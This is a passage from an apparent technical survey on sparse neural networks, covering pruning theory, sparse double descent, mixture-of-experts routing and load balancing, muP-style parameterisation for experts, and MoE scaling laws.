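$$y=\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j^{*}\cdot x)+\xi,$$

where $x$ has $d$ inputs and $\xi$ is noise. A second network with the same number of neurons learns from the examples. Its mask may contain too many connections but must include all the true ones. Gradient descent then recovers the true weights, up to a relative error $\epsilon$ and the effect of the noise, if the number of examples is at least of order

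$$K^6\,\tilde r\,\log(1/\epsilon),$$

ignoring some constants and another logarithm. The number $\tilde r$ lies between an eighth of the average number of connections per neuron and the full average. In a dense network each neuron has $d$ connections, so with 1000 inputs and ten connections per neuron the mask cuts the requirement about 100-fold. The region around the right answer in which the loss is convex, and gradient descent therefore safe, is also larger for the sparser network.

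The theorem needs strong assumptions:

- The inputs are independent normal random numbers.
- The network has one hidden layer with fixed output weights.
- A special procedure, the tensor method, supplies starting weights already inside the convex region.
- Each training step uses fresh examples.

The result assumes a correct mask and a good starting point, which removes most of what makes sparse training hard in practice. A random mask with 1% density would contain all ten true connections of a given neuron with probability $10^{-20}$. The comparison with the dense network is also between numbers of examples that are sufficient, and a dense network might need fewer than its theorem requires. Still, the result gives a precise reason why a good mask could improve test accuracy, which is that the mask already identifies the inputs that matter.

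### Sparse double descent

In dense networks, test error often falls, rises and then falls again as the number of parameters grows. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, explain this with a polynomial fitted to noisy points. The error peaks where there are just enough parameters to fit every point, noise included. Beyond the peak, many polynomials fit perfectly, and gradient descent picks one that uses the high-degree terms sparingly, so the error falls.

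Pruning moves a network along this curve in the opposite direction. He, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Double Descent*, trained small classifiers of digits and images after giving 20%, 40% or 80% of the training examples wrong labels. They repeatedly removed 20% of the remaining weights and retrained. Accuracy at the end of training went through four phases:

| Phase | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
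|---|---|---|
| Light | Like the dense network | Like the dense network |
| Critical | Still high, about to fall | Falls, then starts to recover |
| Sweet | Falls as the network stops fitting wrong labels | Rises, often well above the dense network |
| Collapsed | Falls sharply | Falls sharply |

In the critical phase, a sparse network fits the training data as well as the dense one but does worse on new data. The pattern appeared with magnitude, gradient-based and random pruning, and with several ways of retraining. More label noise moved the critical phase to lower sparsity. The sweet phase generally needed more than 90% sparsity. *The Quest of Finding the Antidote to Sparse Double Descent* (2023) found the same pattern in a ResNet and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at every noise level tested. *DSD$^2$* (2023) examined it in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with only 10% of the labels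 wrong. Someone who stops pruning when accuracy first drops would miss the better networks at higher sparsity.

He and colleagues saw no clear double descent when all the labels were correct. The effect was also much weaker when they recorded each network's best accuracy during training instead of its final accuracy. This best accuracy generally rose with sparsity into the early sweet phase, with only a slight dip on the way. Stopping training early therefore avoids most of the loss in accuracy, and the effect seems to concern how networks fit wrong labels rather than sparse connections in general.

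They also tested a common explanation for pruning's benefits, that it leads to flat minima, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. They restored the pruned weights of a network in the sweet phase and continued training at a small learning rate. The network moved away from its solution and overfitted badly, which should not happen in a wide, flat basin. The distance between the dense network's starting weights and the final weights was a better guide to test accuracy. On the digits, this distance peaked where test accuracy was lowest. On CIFAR the match was looser, and the critical networks were no further from the start than the dense one. The distance is also an imperfect measure because rescaling two neighbouring ReLU layers in opposite ways changes it without changing the function.

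Replacing the starting weights with new random ones under the same mask shifted the critical and sweet phases to lower sparsity. At some sparsities, the new weights therefore outperformed the original ones, the supposed "winning ticket". Both networks follow a similar curve as sparsity increases, so which one performs better depends on where each is on that curve.

### Extra training and extra noise

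Even without wrong labels, moderate pruning often raises test accuracy slightly, which is surprising if larger networks generalise better. In 2022, Tian Jin and colleagues identified two causes. Repeated pruning and retraining trains the network for longer than the dense baseline, and at some sparsities this lowers both training loss and test error. At other sparsities, pruning has a regularising effect, making the network less sensitive to noisy examples.

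Brian Bartoldson and colleagues had proposed a different mechanism in 2020. They measured how far accuracy dropped after each pruning step, before retraining. Pruning that caused larger drops tended to produce networks that generalised better. Setting weights to zero only temporarily gave similar benefits, so they argued that pruning acts like noise injected during training. They also linked less stable pruning to flatter minima, which is hard to reconcile with He and colleagues' experiment, though that experiment used very sparse networks and wrong labels. If noise is the cause, a network that is sparse from the start should not get this benefit, nor should one pruned so gently that its accuracy never drops.

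### Rare examples and changed data

Average accuracy on a test set can hide large changes on part of it. If 2% of the images show something unusual and pruning lowers accuracy on them from 80% to 50%, that drop lowers overall accuracy by only 0.6 points.

Sara Hooker and colleagues reported in 2019 that pruned and dense image classifiers with similar overall accuracy disagreed systematically on a small set of images, and that pruning did disproportionate harm to rare kinds of example. Many of the affected images were atypical or badly labelled, and people also found them harder to classify. The result is consistent with sparse double descent. A network can fit a rare or wrongly labelled training example only by more or less memorising it, and a sparse network has less capacity to do so. This helps generalisation when the labels are wrong but reduces accuracy on rare examples, because training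 does not directly distinguish between the two.

Pruning does not always cause this harm. Eugenia Iofinova, Alexandra Peste and Dan Alistarh found in 2023 that some vision models that kept less than 10% of their weights were as accurate as dense ones and not substantially more biased. At higher sparsities, the models' outputs became less certain, and bias increased with that uncertainty. The dispute is therefore largely about how much and how carefully models are pruned.

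Results on changed data were similarly mixed. Lucas Liebenwein and colleagues found in 2021 that the amount of pruning a network tolerates varies greatly between ordinary test images and harder ones, such as noisy images. In the same year, James Diffenderfer and colleagues found that pruning methods in the style of the lottery ticket could produce subnetworks more robust to corrupted images than the dense network, whereas fine-tuning after pruning and gradual magnitude pruning did not.

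These studies all used image classifiers and predate 2025. Language models usually see most of their training text only a few times, so overfitting is a smaller concern and the main question is how well a sparse model fits the data. Averages such as perplexity can still hide losses on particular tasks. Ajay Jaiswal and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models with 25% to 30% of their weights pruned could already do significantly worse on tasks that need factual knowledge, even where perplexity had hardly changed. Models with at least half their weights removed could still work well when the relevant information was in the prompt. Facts that appear rarely in the training text may be comparable to rare images, though the experiment did not test this directly.

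The newest compression theory does not rule out such harm, because the 2025 theorem of El Cheairi and colleagues controls only the loss averaged over a distribution of inputs. A pruned network can satisfy it and still fail on a small group. They note that an earlier analysis required the pruned network to stay close to the original on every input up to a given size. That analysis could guarantee removing only a share of the weights that shrinks toward zero as networks grow.

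## Training mixture-of-experts networks

Training a mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer means settling both which experts handle which tokens and what each expert computes, and each decision affects the other.

### One token's path through the layer

Designs differ in detail. Jiang and colleagues use the following one. A token arrives as a vector $h$ of $N$ numbers, where $N$ is the model's width. The layer has $M$ experts, and the router holds one weight vector $w_i$ for each of them. The token then passes through four steps:

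1. The router computes a score $r_i=w_i\cdot h$ for every expert and squashes it to a number between 0 and 1, $g_i=1/(1+e^{-r_i})$.
2. The layer picks the $K$ experts with the largest $g_i+b_i$, where $b_i$ is an adjustable bias that helps to spread tokens evenly.
3. Each chosen expert computes $E_i(h)=V_i\,f(U_ih)$, an ordinary network with $N_e$ hidden neurons.
4. The layer outputs the weighted average $\frac1K\sum_{i\text{ chosen}}g_iE_i(h)$, which the model adds to the token's vector.

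Suppose a layer activates two of its four experts, whose scores are 2, 1, 0.5 and −1. The sigmoid function turns these scores into 0.88, 0.73, 0.62 and 0.27. Adding biases of −0.2, 0, 0.15 and 0 gives totals of 0.68, 0.73, 0.77 and 0.27, so the layer picks experts 2 and 3 and outputs $\frac12(0.73E_2+0.62E_3)$. Without the biases, it would have picked experts 1 and 2. The biases affect which experts are chosen but not their weights in the output.

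Many models use a softmax instead, which makes the weights of all the experts add up to 1. Jiang and colleagues saw no significant difference in performance.

### What the backward pass leaves out

A small change in a score usually leaves the chosen set as it was, and at a tie the output jumps. The choice therefore has no useful gradient, and training treats the chosen set as fixed. Scores still get a gradient through the weights $g_i$. If $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, the chain rule gives

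$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}=\frac1K\,g_i(1-g_i)\,\big(\delta\cdot E_i(h)\big)\,h$$

for a chosen expert and zero for the others. The score of a chosen expert rises when its output pointed in a direction that lowers the loss. In the example, expert 1 had the highest score but computed nothing, so this token provides no evidence about whether it would have done better.

Each expert also learns from only part of the batch. If the load is even, an expert's share of the tokens is the activation ratio $\kappa=K/M$. With 500,000 tokens in a batch and one expert in twelve active, each expert learns from about 42,000 tokens, while the attention layers learn from all 500,000. The relative noise in an expert's gradient is then roughly $\sqrt{12}\approx3.5$ times what it would be with the full batch.

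### Collapse and load balancing

Without intervention, a router can come to favour a few experts and neglect the rest, a failure known as expert collapse. This probably happens because the backward pass updates only the experts that received tokens. An expert that receives more tokens gets more training, becomes more useful and earns higher scores. The layer then stores $M$ experts in memory but uses only a few.

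One remedy adds a penalty for uneven loads, an auxiliary loss, to the prediction loss:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{prediction}}+\lambda L_{\text{load}}.$$

The Switch Transformer of William Fedus and colleagues uses the load-balancing penalty $L_{\text{load}}=M\sum_i f_ip_i$, where $M$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the share of tokens sent to expert $i$, and $p_i$ is its average softmax weight. The penalty trains the router through $p_i$, because $f_i$ is computed from counts and has no gradient. If four experts receive 55%, 25%, 15% and 5% of the tokens, and their average weights are 0.4, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.15, the penalty is 1.28, compared with 1 for an even split. Training reduces it mostly by lowering the router's scores for expert 1.

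Jiang and colleagues object that this penalty sends gradients to every weight below the router, so that an expert in layer 1 has to help balance the load in layer 10. They use a method that Lean Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024, which leaves the loss alone and adjusts only the biases after each step:

$$b_i\leftarrow b_i-\eta_{\text{bias}}\,(\text{Load}_i-\kappa).$$

$\text{Load}_i$ is the share of the batch that went to expert $i$. With the loads above, one of four experts active and $\eta_{\text{bias}}=0.01$, the biases change by −0.003, 0, +0.001 and +0.002. The changes always add up to zero because the loads add up to $K$.

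Bias updates do not guarantee balanced loads. When Jiang and colleagues used default settings for every group of weights, the load stayed uneven at every learning rate they tried. When they tuned each group separately, which included cutting the router's learning rate 16-fold, the largest imbalance fell quickly and stayed low. Even loads may also stop experts from specialising as far as the data would allow.

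A router can also fail in the opposite way, by weighting all experts equally. Vankadara, Haas and colleagues (2026), in *How to Scale Mixture-of-Experts*, trained layers with a fixed number of experts, using softmax weights to combine all of them for every token. As the model grew wider, the router's gradient shrank, the weights stayed equal and the experts remained identical throughout training. Making the experts differ requires something such as top-K selection, noise in the scores or random starting biases.

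### Why routing can help

The clearest theoretical case for routing concerns data that fall into clusters. *Towards Understanding the Mixture-of-Experts Layer in Deep Learning* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2022) constructs a classification problem with clustered data that a single expert cannot learn well. Each example is a set of patches. Each cluster $k$ has a direction $c_k$ that identifies it and a direction $v_k$ whose sign gives the label. An example from cluster 1 with label $+1$ contains the patches $c_1$ and $v_1$, a distractor from another cluster ($v_2$ or $-v_2$), and random noise.

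A single convolutional expert gives each patch a score $s$ and adds the scores up, predicting $+1$ if the total is positive. Leaving out the noise, consider the examples in which $v_1$ and $v_2$ have opposite signs:

| Cluster | Patches | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $v_1,\ -v_2,\ c_1$ | $+1$ |
| 2 | $v_1,\ -v_2,\ c_2$ | $-1$ |
| 1 | $-v_1,\ v_2,\ c_1$ | $-1$ |
| 2 | $-v_1,\ v_2,\ c_2$ | $+1$ |

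The top two rows differ only in the cluster patch, so getting both right requires $s(c_1)>s(c_2)$. The bottom two rows require $s(c_1)<s(c_2)$. The expert therefore gets at least one of the four wrong. These rows are half of the eight equally likely combinations of cluster and signs, so the error is at least one in eight, however wide the expert is.

With several experts, the router can use $c_k$ to send each cluster to its own experts, which then only have to detect the sign of $v_k$. Chen and colleagues proved that gradient descent finds this solution when the experts are two-layer convolutional networks with a non-linearity. The non-linearity makes an expert that starts slightly better aligned with one cluster's direction learn that direction much faster. The experts specialise while the router still distributes inputs almost evenly, and the router then learns from the differences between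 experts.

The proof assumes that the clusters exist, that all directions are perpendicular and that a separate patch identifies the cluster. The lower bound for a single expert covers only networks that score each patch separately and add the scores. A deeper dense network could combine $c_k$ with $v_k$ and avoid the contradiction, so the theorem does not show that dense networks in general need routing.

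Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues (2025) studied regression in *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure*. In each cluster, the target depends on the input through a single direction. How hard it is to find this direction by stochastic gradient descent depends on the information exponent, which is the order of the lowest non-constant polynomial term in the target. For example, suppose the target is a cubic term plus a linear term in one cluster, and the same cubic term minus the linear term in another. Each cluster has exponent 1, but in the pooled data the linear terms cancel and the exponent is 3. In the standard theory for a single direction, this raises the number of examples needed from about $d$ to about $d^2$ for $d$ inputs. Kawata and colleagues proved that a plain network fails to detect the clusters, while a mixture of experts succeeds because each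 expert can learn the simpler function of one cluster.

Both results give a reason routing could help beyond reducing computation, but they do not measure how clustered real text is, so they do not predict the size of the benefit in a language model.

### Four sizes that can grow

muP aims to keep good hyperparameters stable as a dense network widens, and it treats weights differently depending on which of their dimensions grow. Output weights, which connect a growing layer to one of fixed size, are initialised smaller than weights between two growing layers. In an MoE, the model's width $N$, the expert width $N_e$, the number of experts $M$ and the number of active experts $K$ can all grow. The router maps $N$ numbers to $M$ scores, so its weights count as output weights only if $M$ stays fixed while $N$ grows.

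In *μ-Parameterization for Mixture of Experts*, Małaśnicki, Ciebiera and colleagues (August 2025) tested the simplest case, widening the model and its experts together while keeping $M$ and $K$ fixed. They treated the router as an output weight. The best learning rate stayed nearly the same at every width, whereas under standard settings it depended strongly on width. Tuning at width 128 takes over 250 times less computation than one full run at width 2048. The test gives little evidence about the router, because a simpler scheme that applied the dense rules to the experts and left the router alone worked as well.

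Transfer broke down when the granularity was changed by dividing each expert's width by some factor and multiplying $M$ and $K$ by the same factor. This keeps the total and active parameter counts about the same, but the shape assumptions behind the rules no longer hold.

### Growth at a fixed activation ratio

Jiang and colleagues, in January 2026, let all of these sizes grow, and the depth too, but held the activation ratio $\kappa$ constant. They require the output of every single expert, and not only the layer's total, to change by a similar amount at each step. With $N_e$ growing at least in proportion to $N$, this leads to the following rules for Adam, up to constants tuned on a small model:

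| Weights | Typical starting size | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Router | $1/N$ | $1/N$ |
| Expert input $U_i$ | $1/\sqrt N$ | $1/N$ |
| Expert output $V_i$ | $\sqrt N/N_e$ | $1/N_e$ |
| Biases | 0 | constant |

The unusual entry is the starting size of $V_i$. The standard rule is $1/\sqrt{N_e}$, so doubling the expert width at a fixed model width divides the starting weights by $\sqrt2$, whereas the new rule halves them. In a direct comparison, with the standard rule the loss curve early in training changed as the experts grew, but with the new rule it did not.

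The base model had 51 million parameters, of which each token used 38 million. Its width was 512, and it had eight layers with four experts each, one of them active. Jiang and colleagues enlarged the width, depth, number of experts and expert size one at a time, and in some runs together, up to about two billion parameters. The best learning rate and initialisation scale did not change, either with a quarter of the experts active or, on a different dataset, with a twelfth. The early loss curves of models of different sizes overlapped.

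These runs used only about a billion tokens, which is very little for a model with two billion parameters, and the learning rate rose throughout the first half of each run. The settings still transferred in a longer check with 124 million active parameters and 2.5 billion tokens.

The best learning rate did not transfer when the activation ratio, the share of experts that are active, changed. With one active expert, the best learning rate shifted as the total number of experts grew, and training became unstable at 100 experts. As experts are added, each one trains on a smaller share of the batch, while the attention layers still use all of it. This is consistent with the finding that a lower activation ratio lowers the best learning rate. MoE models still have no counterpart to SmuPar, which corrects for changing density in weight-sparse networks.

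The theory behind the rules is a dynamical mean-field theory. It replaces a huge number of interacting parts with one typical part that responds only to averages over the rest, and in the infinite limit those averages follow definite equations without randomness. For an MoE it has three levels:

- A typical neuron in the token's vector depends on averages over neurons and experts.
- A typical expert depends on those averages and on averages over its own neurons.
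- A typical neuron inside an expert depends on all of these.

The router activates the experts whose scores exceed a threshold, set so that a share $\kappa$ of them do. The limiting equations therefore depend on $\kappa$ but not on the number of experts. They also don't depend on the ratio $N_e/N$, provided that $N/(N_eML)$ shrinks to zero, where $L$ is the number of layers. In the base model, $N/(N_eML)$ is already 1/32. The derivation covers continuous-time gradient descent in a network without attention, so the evidence for transformers trained with Adam comes from the experiments.

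### Where muP falls short

Vankadara and colleagues, in May 2026, also kept the activation ratio fixed, but reached a less favourable verdict. They distinguish three regimes of growth and derive a version of muP for each. Regime I is the case that Małaśnicki and colleagues had treated, and there muP worked. In the other two, the number of experts grows along with the width, and muP gave neither reliable transfer nor steady improvement with size. They trace the failure to the step that averages the experts' outputs. With $a_i$ for the hidden activity of expert $i$, the superscript 0 for starting values and $\Delta$ for changes since then, the average is

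$$\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M g_i\Big(V_i^0a_i^0+\Delta V_i\,a_i+V_i^0\,\Delta a_i\Big).$$

The sum runs over all $M$ experts because a top-K choice at a fixed ratio does not change how the terms scale. The average of the $M$ contributions shrinks like $1/\sqrt M$ if they point in unrelated directions, because they partly cancel, but keeps its size if they share a direction.

| Contribution to the average | Fixed expert width (regime II) | Growing expert width (regime III) |
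|---|---|---|
| Output of the starting weights | $1/\sqrt M$ | $1/\sqrt M$ |
| Updates to $V_i$ | constant | constant |
| Changes in the layer's input, passed through the starting weights | $1/\sqrt M$ | $1/\sqrt M$ |
| Updates to $U_i$, passed through $V_i^0$ | $1/\sqrt M$ | constant |

The same error signal $\delta$ drives the updates to $V_i$ in every expert, so these updates do not cancel. Updates to $U_i$ reach the output as $V_i^0(V_i^0)^\top\delta$. If the experts are about as wide as the model, the matrix $V_i^0(V_i^0)^\top$ is close to a multiple of the identity, and every expert again contributes along $\delta$. But an expert with 16 hidden neurons in a model of width 4096, for example, contributes only within its own random 16-dimensional subspace, and the subspaces of different experts are unrelated.

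Going from 8 to 256 experts therefore shrinks some contributions 5.7-fold and leaves others unchanged. The muP conditions allow this because they only require updates to reach a stable size at some point in training. The shrinking contributions are still large enough to drive early learning in small networks, but learning starts late in large ones, and after 1000 steps some of the terms were still shrinking with width. A higher learning rate would enlarge them but make the correctly sized terms blow up. The best learning rate therefore drifted towards the largest stable one, and performance often got worse with size.

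### A different correction in each regime

Vankadara and colleagues also require each of these contributions, and its counterpart in the backward pass, to keep a comparable size. The resulting rules are the maximally scale-stable parameterisation (MSSP).

| Regime | What grows | Behaviour under muP | Change in MSSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $N$ and $N_e$ | Settings transfer and results improve with size | The router starts at zero |
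| II | $N$, $M$ and $K$ | Transfer fails and larger models can do worse | The starting variance of $V_i$ rises from $1/N_e$ to $M/N_e$ |
| III | $N$, $N_e$, $M$ and $K$ | Similar problems, milder with Adam | All experts start from the same weights |

In regime I, the change made almost no difference to results. In regime II, the larger variance makes each expert's random contributions $\sqrt M$ times bigger, which exactly offsets the cancellation. Each expert's output therefore grows like $\sqrt M$, so it is 16 times larger with 256 experts. Only the average of these outputs affects training, although at very large $M$ the large intermediate values could cause rounding problems. In regime III, the experts start with identical weights, so nothing cancels, and the router makes them diverge during training.

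The corrections are not interchangeable. The larger variance would make gradients inside wide experts too large by a factor of $\sqrt N$, and shared starting weights would repair only some of the imbalances between narrow experts. A normalisation layer after the average does not help either, because it rescales all the contributions together and leaves their proportions unchanged.

The strongest tests used a network with a single MoE layer, trained in one pass over 50,000 small photographs. Vankadara and colleagues tuned six settings jointly at width 128, with at least 15,625 runs for each combination of regime and method, and gave muP the same tuning budget as MSSP. In regimes II and III, the best learning rate under MSSP stayed roughly constant as the network grew, and performance improved, with both plain gradient descent and Adam.

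The benefit for language models is much less clear. In transformers trained on 2.5 billion tokens, the learning rate transferred more cleanly with MSSP, but the two parameterisations performed about equally well. Half the experts were active in these models, compared with 8 out of 256 in DeepSeek-R1, and the theory does not yet cover a falling fraction of active experts. The mean-field derivations are not fully rigorous mathematically, and the rules for Adam rest on heuristic arguments.

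### How far the accounts agree

| | Małaśnicki and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues | Vankadara and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What grows | Model and expert width | Width, depth, number and size of experts | Three combinations of width, expert width and number of experts |
| Activation ratio | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Is muP enough? | For width, but not for granularity | Yes, in an extended form | Only if the number of experts is fixed |

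The two 2026 papers are closer mathematically than their conclusions suggest. In regime III, Vankadara and colleagues derive the same muP rules for Adam as Jiang and colleagues, apart from the router's starting size and the small constant in Adam's denominator. Both limits also contain the same cancellation. In Jiang and colleagues' equations, the random part of the averaged output has a variance proportional to $N/(N_eM)$, which vanishes as the number of experts grows. They accept this as a property of the limit, while Vankadara and colleagues treat it as a defect to remove.

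The two papers may agree on regime II. Jiang and colleagues proposed their rules only for experts that widen with the model. If the rules are applied to experts of fixed width, the starting size they give, $\sqrt N/N_e$, grows like $\sqrt N$. The MSSP starting size, $\sqrt{M/N_e}$, grows at the same rate when $M$ increases in proportion to $N$, and the learning rates match too. The muP version that fails in regime II keeps the starting size constant. Jiang and colleagues did not test this case, but their rule seems to include the correction already.

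The remaining question is whether independently initialised experts are good enough in regime III. Jiang and colleagues mostly enlarged one dimension at a time, in transformers trained with Adam, and larger models did better without retuning. Vankadara and colleagues enlarged all the dimensions together, and saw the clearest failures with plain gradient descent in a network without normalisation or skip connections. With Adam, the best learning rate for that network moved much less, though performance levelled off as the network grew. For transformers trained with Adam at a fixed activation ratio, the extended muP rules look adequate at the sizes tested so far. The cancellation grows with the number of experts, so the case for shared starting weights would be strongest in models with hundreds of wide experts, which neither group trained.

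## Scaling laws for mixture-of-experts models

The muP rules for MoE models keep learning rates stable while the activation ratio stays fixed, but they do not determine the best ratio. Researchers look for it by fitting scaling laws to many small models.

### Two sizes instead of one

An MoE has two sizes. Its total parameters, $N_{\text{tot}}$, determine the memory it needs, and its active parameters, $N_{\text{act}}$, determine the arithmetic per token.

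Papers measure the gap between a model's total and active size in different ways. A layer that uses one expert in 64 has an activation ratio of 1.6%. Papers that count inactive experts call this a sparsity of 98.4%, and *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) writes it as 64. *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) also counts shared experts, which process every token, so 8 of 256 routed experts plus one shared expert give a ratio of 3.5% instead of 3.1%. Other papers count parameters instead of experts. That share is larger because it includes the attention weights, which every token uses. In *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the test model Ling-mini-beta activates 3.4% of its experts but 4.9% of its parameters.

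In 2022 Aidan Clark and others modelled how loss on a fixed dataset depends on model size and the number of experts, with every expert as wide as the dense layer it replaced. In 2024 Jakub Krajewski and others added granularity as a variable, which measures how finely a layer is divided into smaller experts. In 2025 Samira Abnar and others added the share of inactive experts, and found that at a fixed total size a larger training budget favours less sparsity. The same year, Jan Ludziejewski and others modelled loss as a joint function of active parameters, the number of experts and training tokens. Adding experts lowered the loss for a given amount of arithmetic but increased the memory needed.

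### A formula with terms for sparsity

Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, combined these variables in a formula fitted to about 150 models with up to 79 billion total parameters:

$$L=a\,N_{\text{tot}}^{-\alpha}+b\,D^{-\beta}+c\,q^{-\lambda}+j\,q^{-\delta}\,G^{-\eta}\,N_{\text{tot}}^{-\gamma}+e.$$

$D$ is the number of training tokens, and $q=N_{\text{act}}/N_{\text{tot}}$ is the active share of the parameters. Sarkar and colleagues call the inactive share, $1-q$, the sparsity. $G$ is the width of the dense layer that the experts replace divided by the width of one expert. The terms with $a$, $b$ and $e$ form the dense law, and those with $c$ and $j$ are added for sparsity. The table applies the published constants to three models with $G=4$, each trained on 1.42 trillion tokens.

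| Term | What it stands for | 330B total, 4.4% active | 48B total, 30% active | 330B total, 30% active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | Too few stored parameters | 0.525 | 0.642 | 0.525 |
| $b$ | Too little data | 0.270 | 0.270 | 0.270 |
| $c$ | Sparsity, at any size | 0.270 | 0.212 | 0.212 |
| $j$ | Sparsity, less harmful in large models with small experts | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| $e$ | Error that remains | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0.313 |
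| Predicted loss | | 1.390 | 1.443 | 1.324 |
| Relative arithmetic | | 1 | 1 | 6.8 |

With the same amount of computation, the sparse 330B model reaches a lower loss than the 48B model because the benefit of its extra stored parameters outweighs the harm from its sparsity. At the same total size, activating 30% of the parameters instead of 4.4% lowers the loss further but requires 6.8 times as much computation.

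All three models have far more active parameters than the largest model in the fit, which has 2.7 billion. The data determine only $\beta$ and $\eta$ uniquely. The other constants can shift together without worsening the fit, so the rows for capacity and sparsity do not measure separate effects. Some of the penalty for sparsity could also come from poor tuning, because Sarkar and colleagues set the learning rates from total compute alone. In the 1,800 runs of *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity*, the best learning rate and batch size also depended on the activation ratio.

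### Why the best sparsity differs between papers

Two studies from 2025 seem to contradict each other. Tian and colleagues enlarged the pool from 2 experts to 256 while keeping the arithmetic per token, the number of active experts and their size fixed. This lowered the activation ratio from 100% to 0.8%. The loss kept falling as the pool grew, at every training budget they tried.

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*, instead fixed the total size and the number of active experts. They raised the active share by making the experts larger and fewer, and the loss fell and then rose. When the numbers of active and shared experts are at their best values, their formula becomes

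$$L=A\left(\frac{1}{N_{\text{tot}}^{\alpha}}+\frac{k}{N_{\text{act}}^{\alpha}}+h\,\frac{N_{\text{act}}}{N_{\text{tot}}}\right)+\frac{a}{N_{\text{tot}}^{\alpha}}+\frac{b}{D^{\beta}}+\frac{c}{N_{\text{act}}^{\alpha}}+\epsilon,$$

where $A$ is about 1.63 and the constants differ from those above. More active parameters shrink the terms with $k$ and $c$ but enlarge the one with $h$. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best active share

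$$\left(\frac{N_{\text{act}}}{N_{\text{tot}}}\right)^{*}=\left(\frac{\alpha\,(Ak+c)}{A\,h\,N_{\text{tot}}^{\alpha}}\right)^{1/(1+\alpha)}.$$

The fitted $\alpha$ is 0.238, so each tenfold increase in total size multiplies the best share by about 0.64. The best share falls from 40% at 30 billion total parameters to 22% at 671 billion.

The same formula agrees with Tian and colleagues if the number of active parameters stays fixed instead, because every term that contains $N_{\text{tot}}$ then shrinks as the model grows. With 3 billion active parameters, going from 30 to 300 billion total lowers the predicted loss by about 0.06, although the active share falls from 10% to 1%. The two results therefore apply to different constraints. Adding experts helps when compute is limited and memory is plentiful, while activating a larger share helps when memory is the limit, until there are too few experts.

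The optimal active share at a fixed total size also depends on how Zhao and colleagues varied that share. They note that raising it by activating more experts, instead of enlarging them, generally lowers the loss. The optimum is also shallow. For a 30-billion-parameter model, activating 10% of the parameters instead of 40% raises the predicted loss by only 0.026 and needs a quarter of the active parameters.

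They therefore also give a practical optimum, the point where activating another 1% of the parameters lowers the loss by less than 0.005. This optimum falls between 5% and 9% of parameters active, but a threshold of 0.001 moves it to between 11% and 22%. The 0.005 threshold is slightly smaller than the formula's average error on validation models, 0.0059, although errors for neighbouring configurations probably partly cancel.

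### How much arithmetic routing saves

Tian and colleagues summarise the gain as efficiency leverage, the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute an MoE needs to reach the same loss. It grows as the activation ratio falls and as the training budget rises. Their fitted law predicted a leverage above seven for an activation ratio of 3.1% and a budget of $10^{22}$ operations.

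To test this, they trained Ling-mini-beta, with 0.85 billion active parameters, and a dense model with 6.1 billion, each on a trillion tokens. Ling-mini-beta reached a slightly lower training loss and did slightly better on other tasks, using about a seventh of the arithmetic. However, it stores 17.5 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as the dense model.

An MoE should also divide its compute budget differently from a dense model. In their fits, the best MoE at $10^{20}$ operations uses about 35% less arithmetic per token than the best dense model and trains on 1.5 times as many tokens.

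Dividing a layer into smaller experts helps up to a point. Tian and colleagues found that a granularity between 8 and 12 worked best, while Sarkar and colleagues saw improvement up to 4 and then a levelling off. The two groups measure granularity differently. An expert half as wide as the token's vector has a granularity of 4 for Tian and colleagues, 5 for Sarkar and colleagues and 8 for Krajewski and others. On Tian and colleagues' scale, the gains Sarkar and colleagues saw stopped between 3 and 6. Uneven loads may explain part of the remaining difference, since Tian and colleagues found that poor balance favours larger experts.

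### Dividing compute between experts and attention

The active parameters include attention, the part of a transformer that combines information across tokens. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts*, varied the ratio $r$ of expert arithmetic to attention arithmetic while holding their sum fixed. The best ratio followed

$$r^{*}=\alpha_r\,C^{\beta_r},\qquad \alpha_r=6.7\times10^{-5}(1-S)^{-1.23},\qquad \beta_r=0.24\,(1-S)^{0.21},$$

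where $C$ is the compute and $S$ is the share of inactive experts. Larger budgets therefore favour the experts, more strongly when more of them are active. With half the experts active, a hundredfold increase in compute raises the best ratio 2.6-fold, compared with 1.7-fold when 3% are active.

Li and colleagues also added $r$ to a loss formula. They left every model with 97.67% sparsity out of the fit, and the formula still predicted those models' losses well. But they print an irreducible loss of 13.7, which is the loss from guessing uniformly among about 900,000 tokens. Vocabularies are usually far smaller, so at least one printed coefficient must be wrong. The choice of $r$ may also matter little in practice, because Tian and colleagues saw only minor effects when attention took 20% to 50% of the arithmetic.

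### The cheapest model on a real cluster

Laboratories pay for machine time rather than operations, so Sarkar and colleagues combined their loss formula with a model of the share of a cluster's peak speed that each design can use. That share falls as experts become smaller and more numerous, because processors have to exchange tokens to send each one to its experts, and the matrix multiplication inside each expert becomes too small to run efficiently. The researchers estimated that, on 512 processors, an operation takes 1.7 times as long in the sparsest design as in the densest, and 2.7 times as long with the finest experts as with the coarsest.

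If the budget counts only operations, the best sparsity is the highest in the fitted range, 98.5%. If the budget is a fixed cluster for a fixed number of days, the best sparsity is between 91.5% and 96.3%. On 256 processors for 20 days, the sparse 330B model from the table above, with two of 96 experts active, had the lowest predicted loss, although it used only about 12% of the cluster's peak speed. A denser model performed 58% more useful operations in the same time but had a higher predicted loss.

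They also trained four models with 66 to 250 billion total parameters. For much of the run, the 126B model, which had the most fine-grained experts, needed fewer operations than the 250B model to reach a given loss. When the two were compared by machine time, the 250B model overtook it much earlier because it used the hardware about 1.2 times as efficiently. The two loss curves nearly merged towards the end, so the results modestly support the method.

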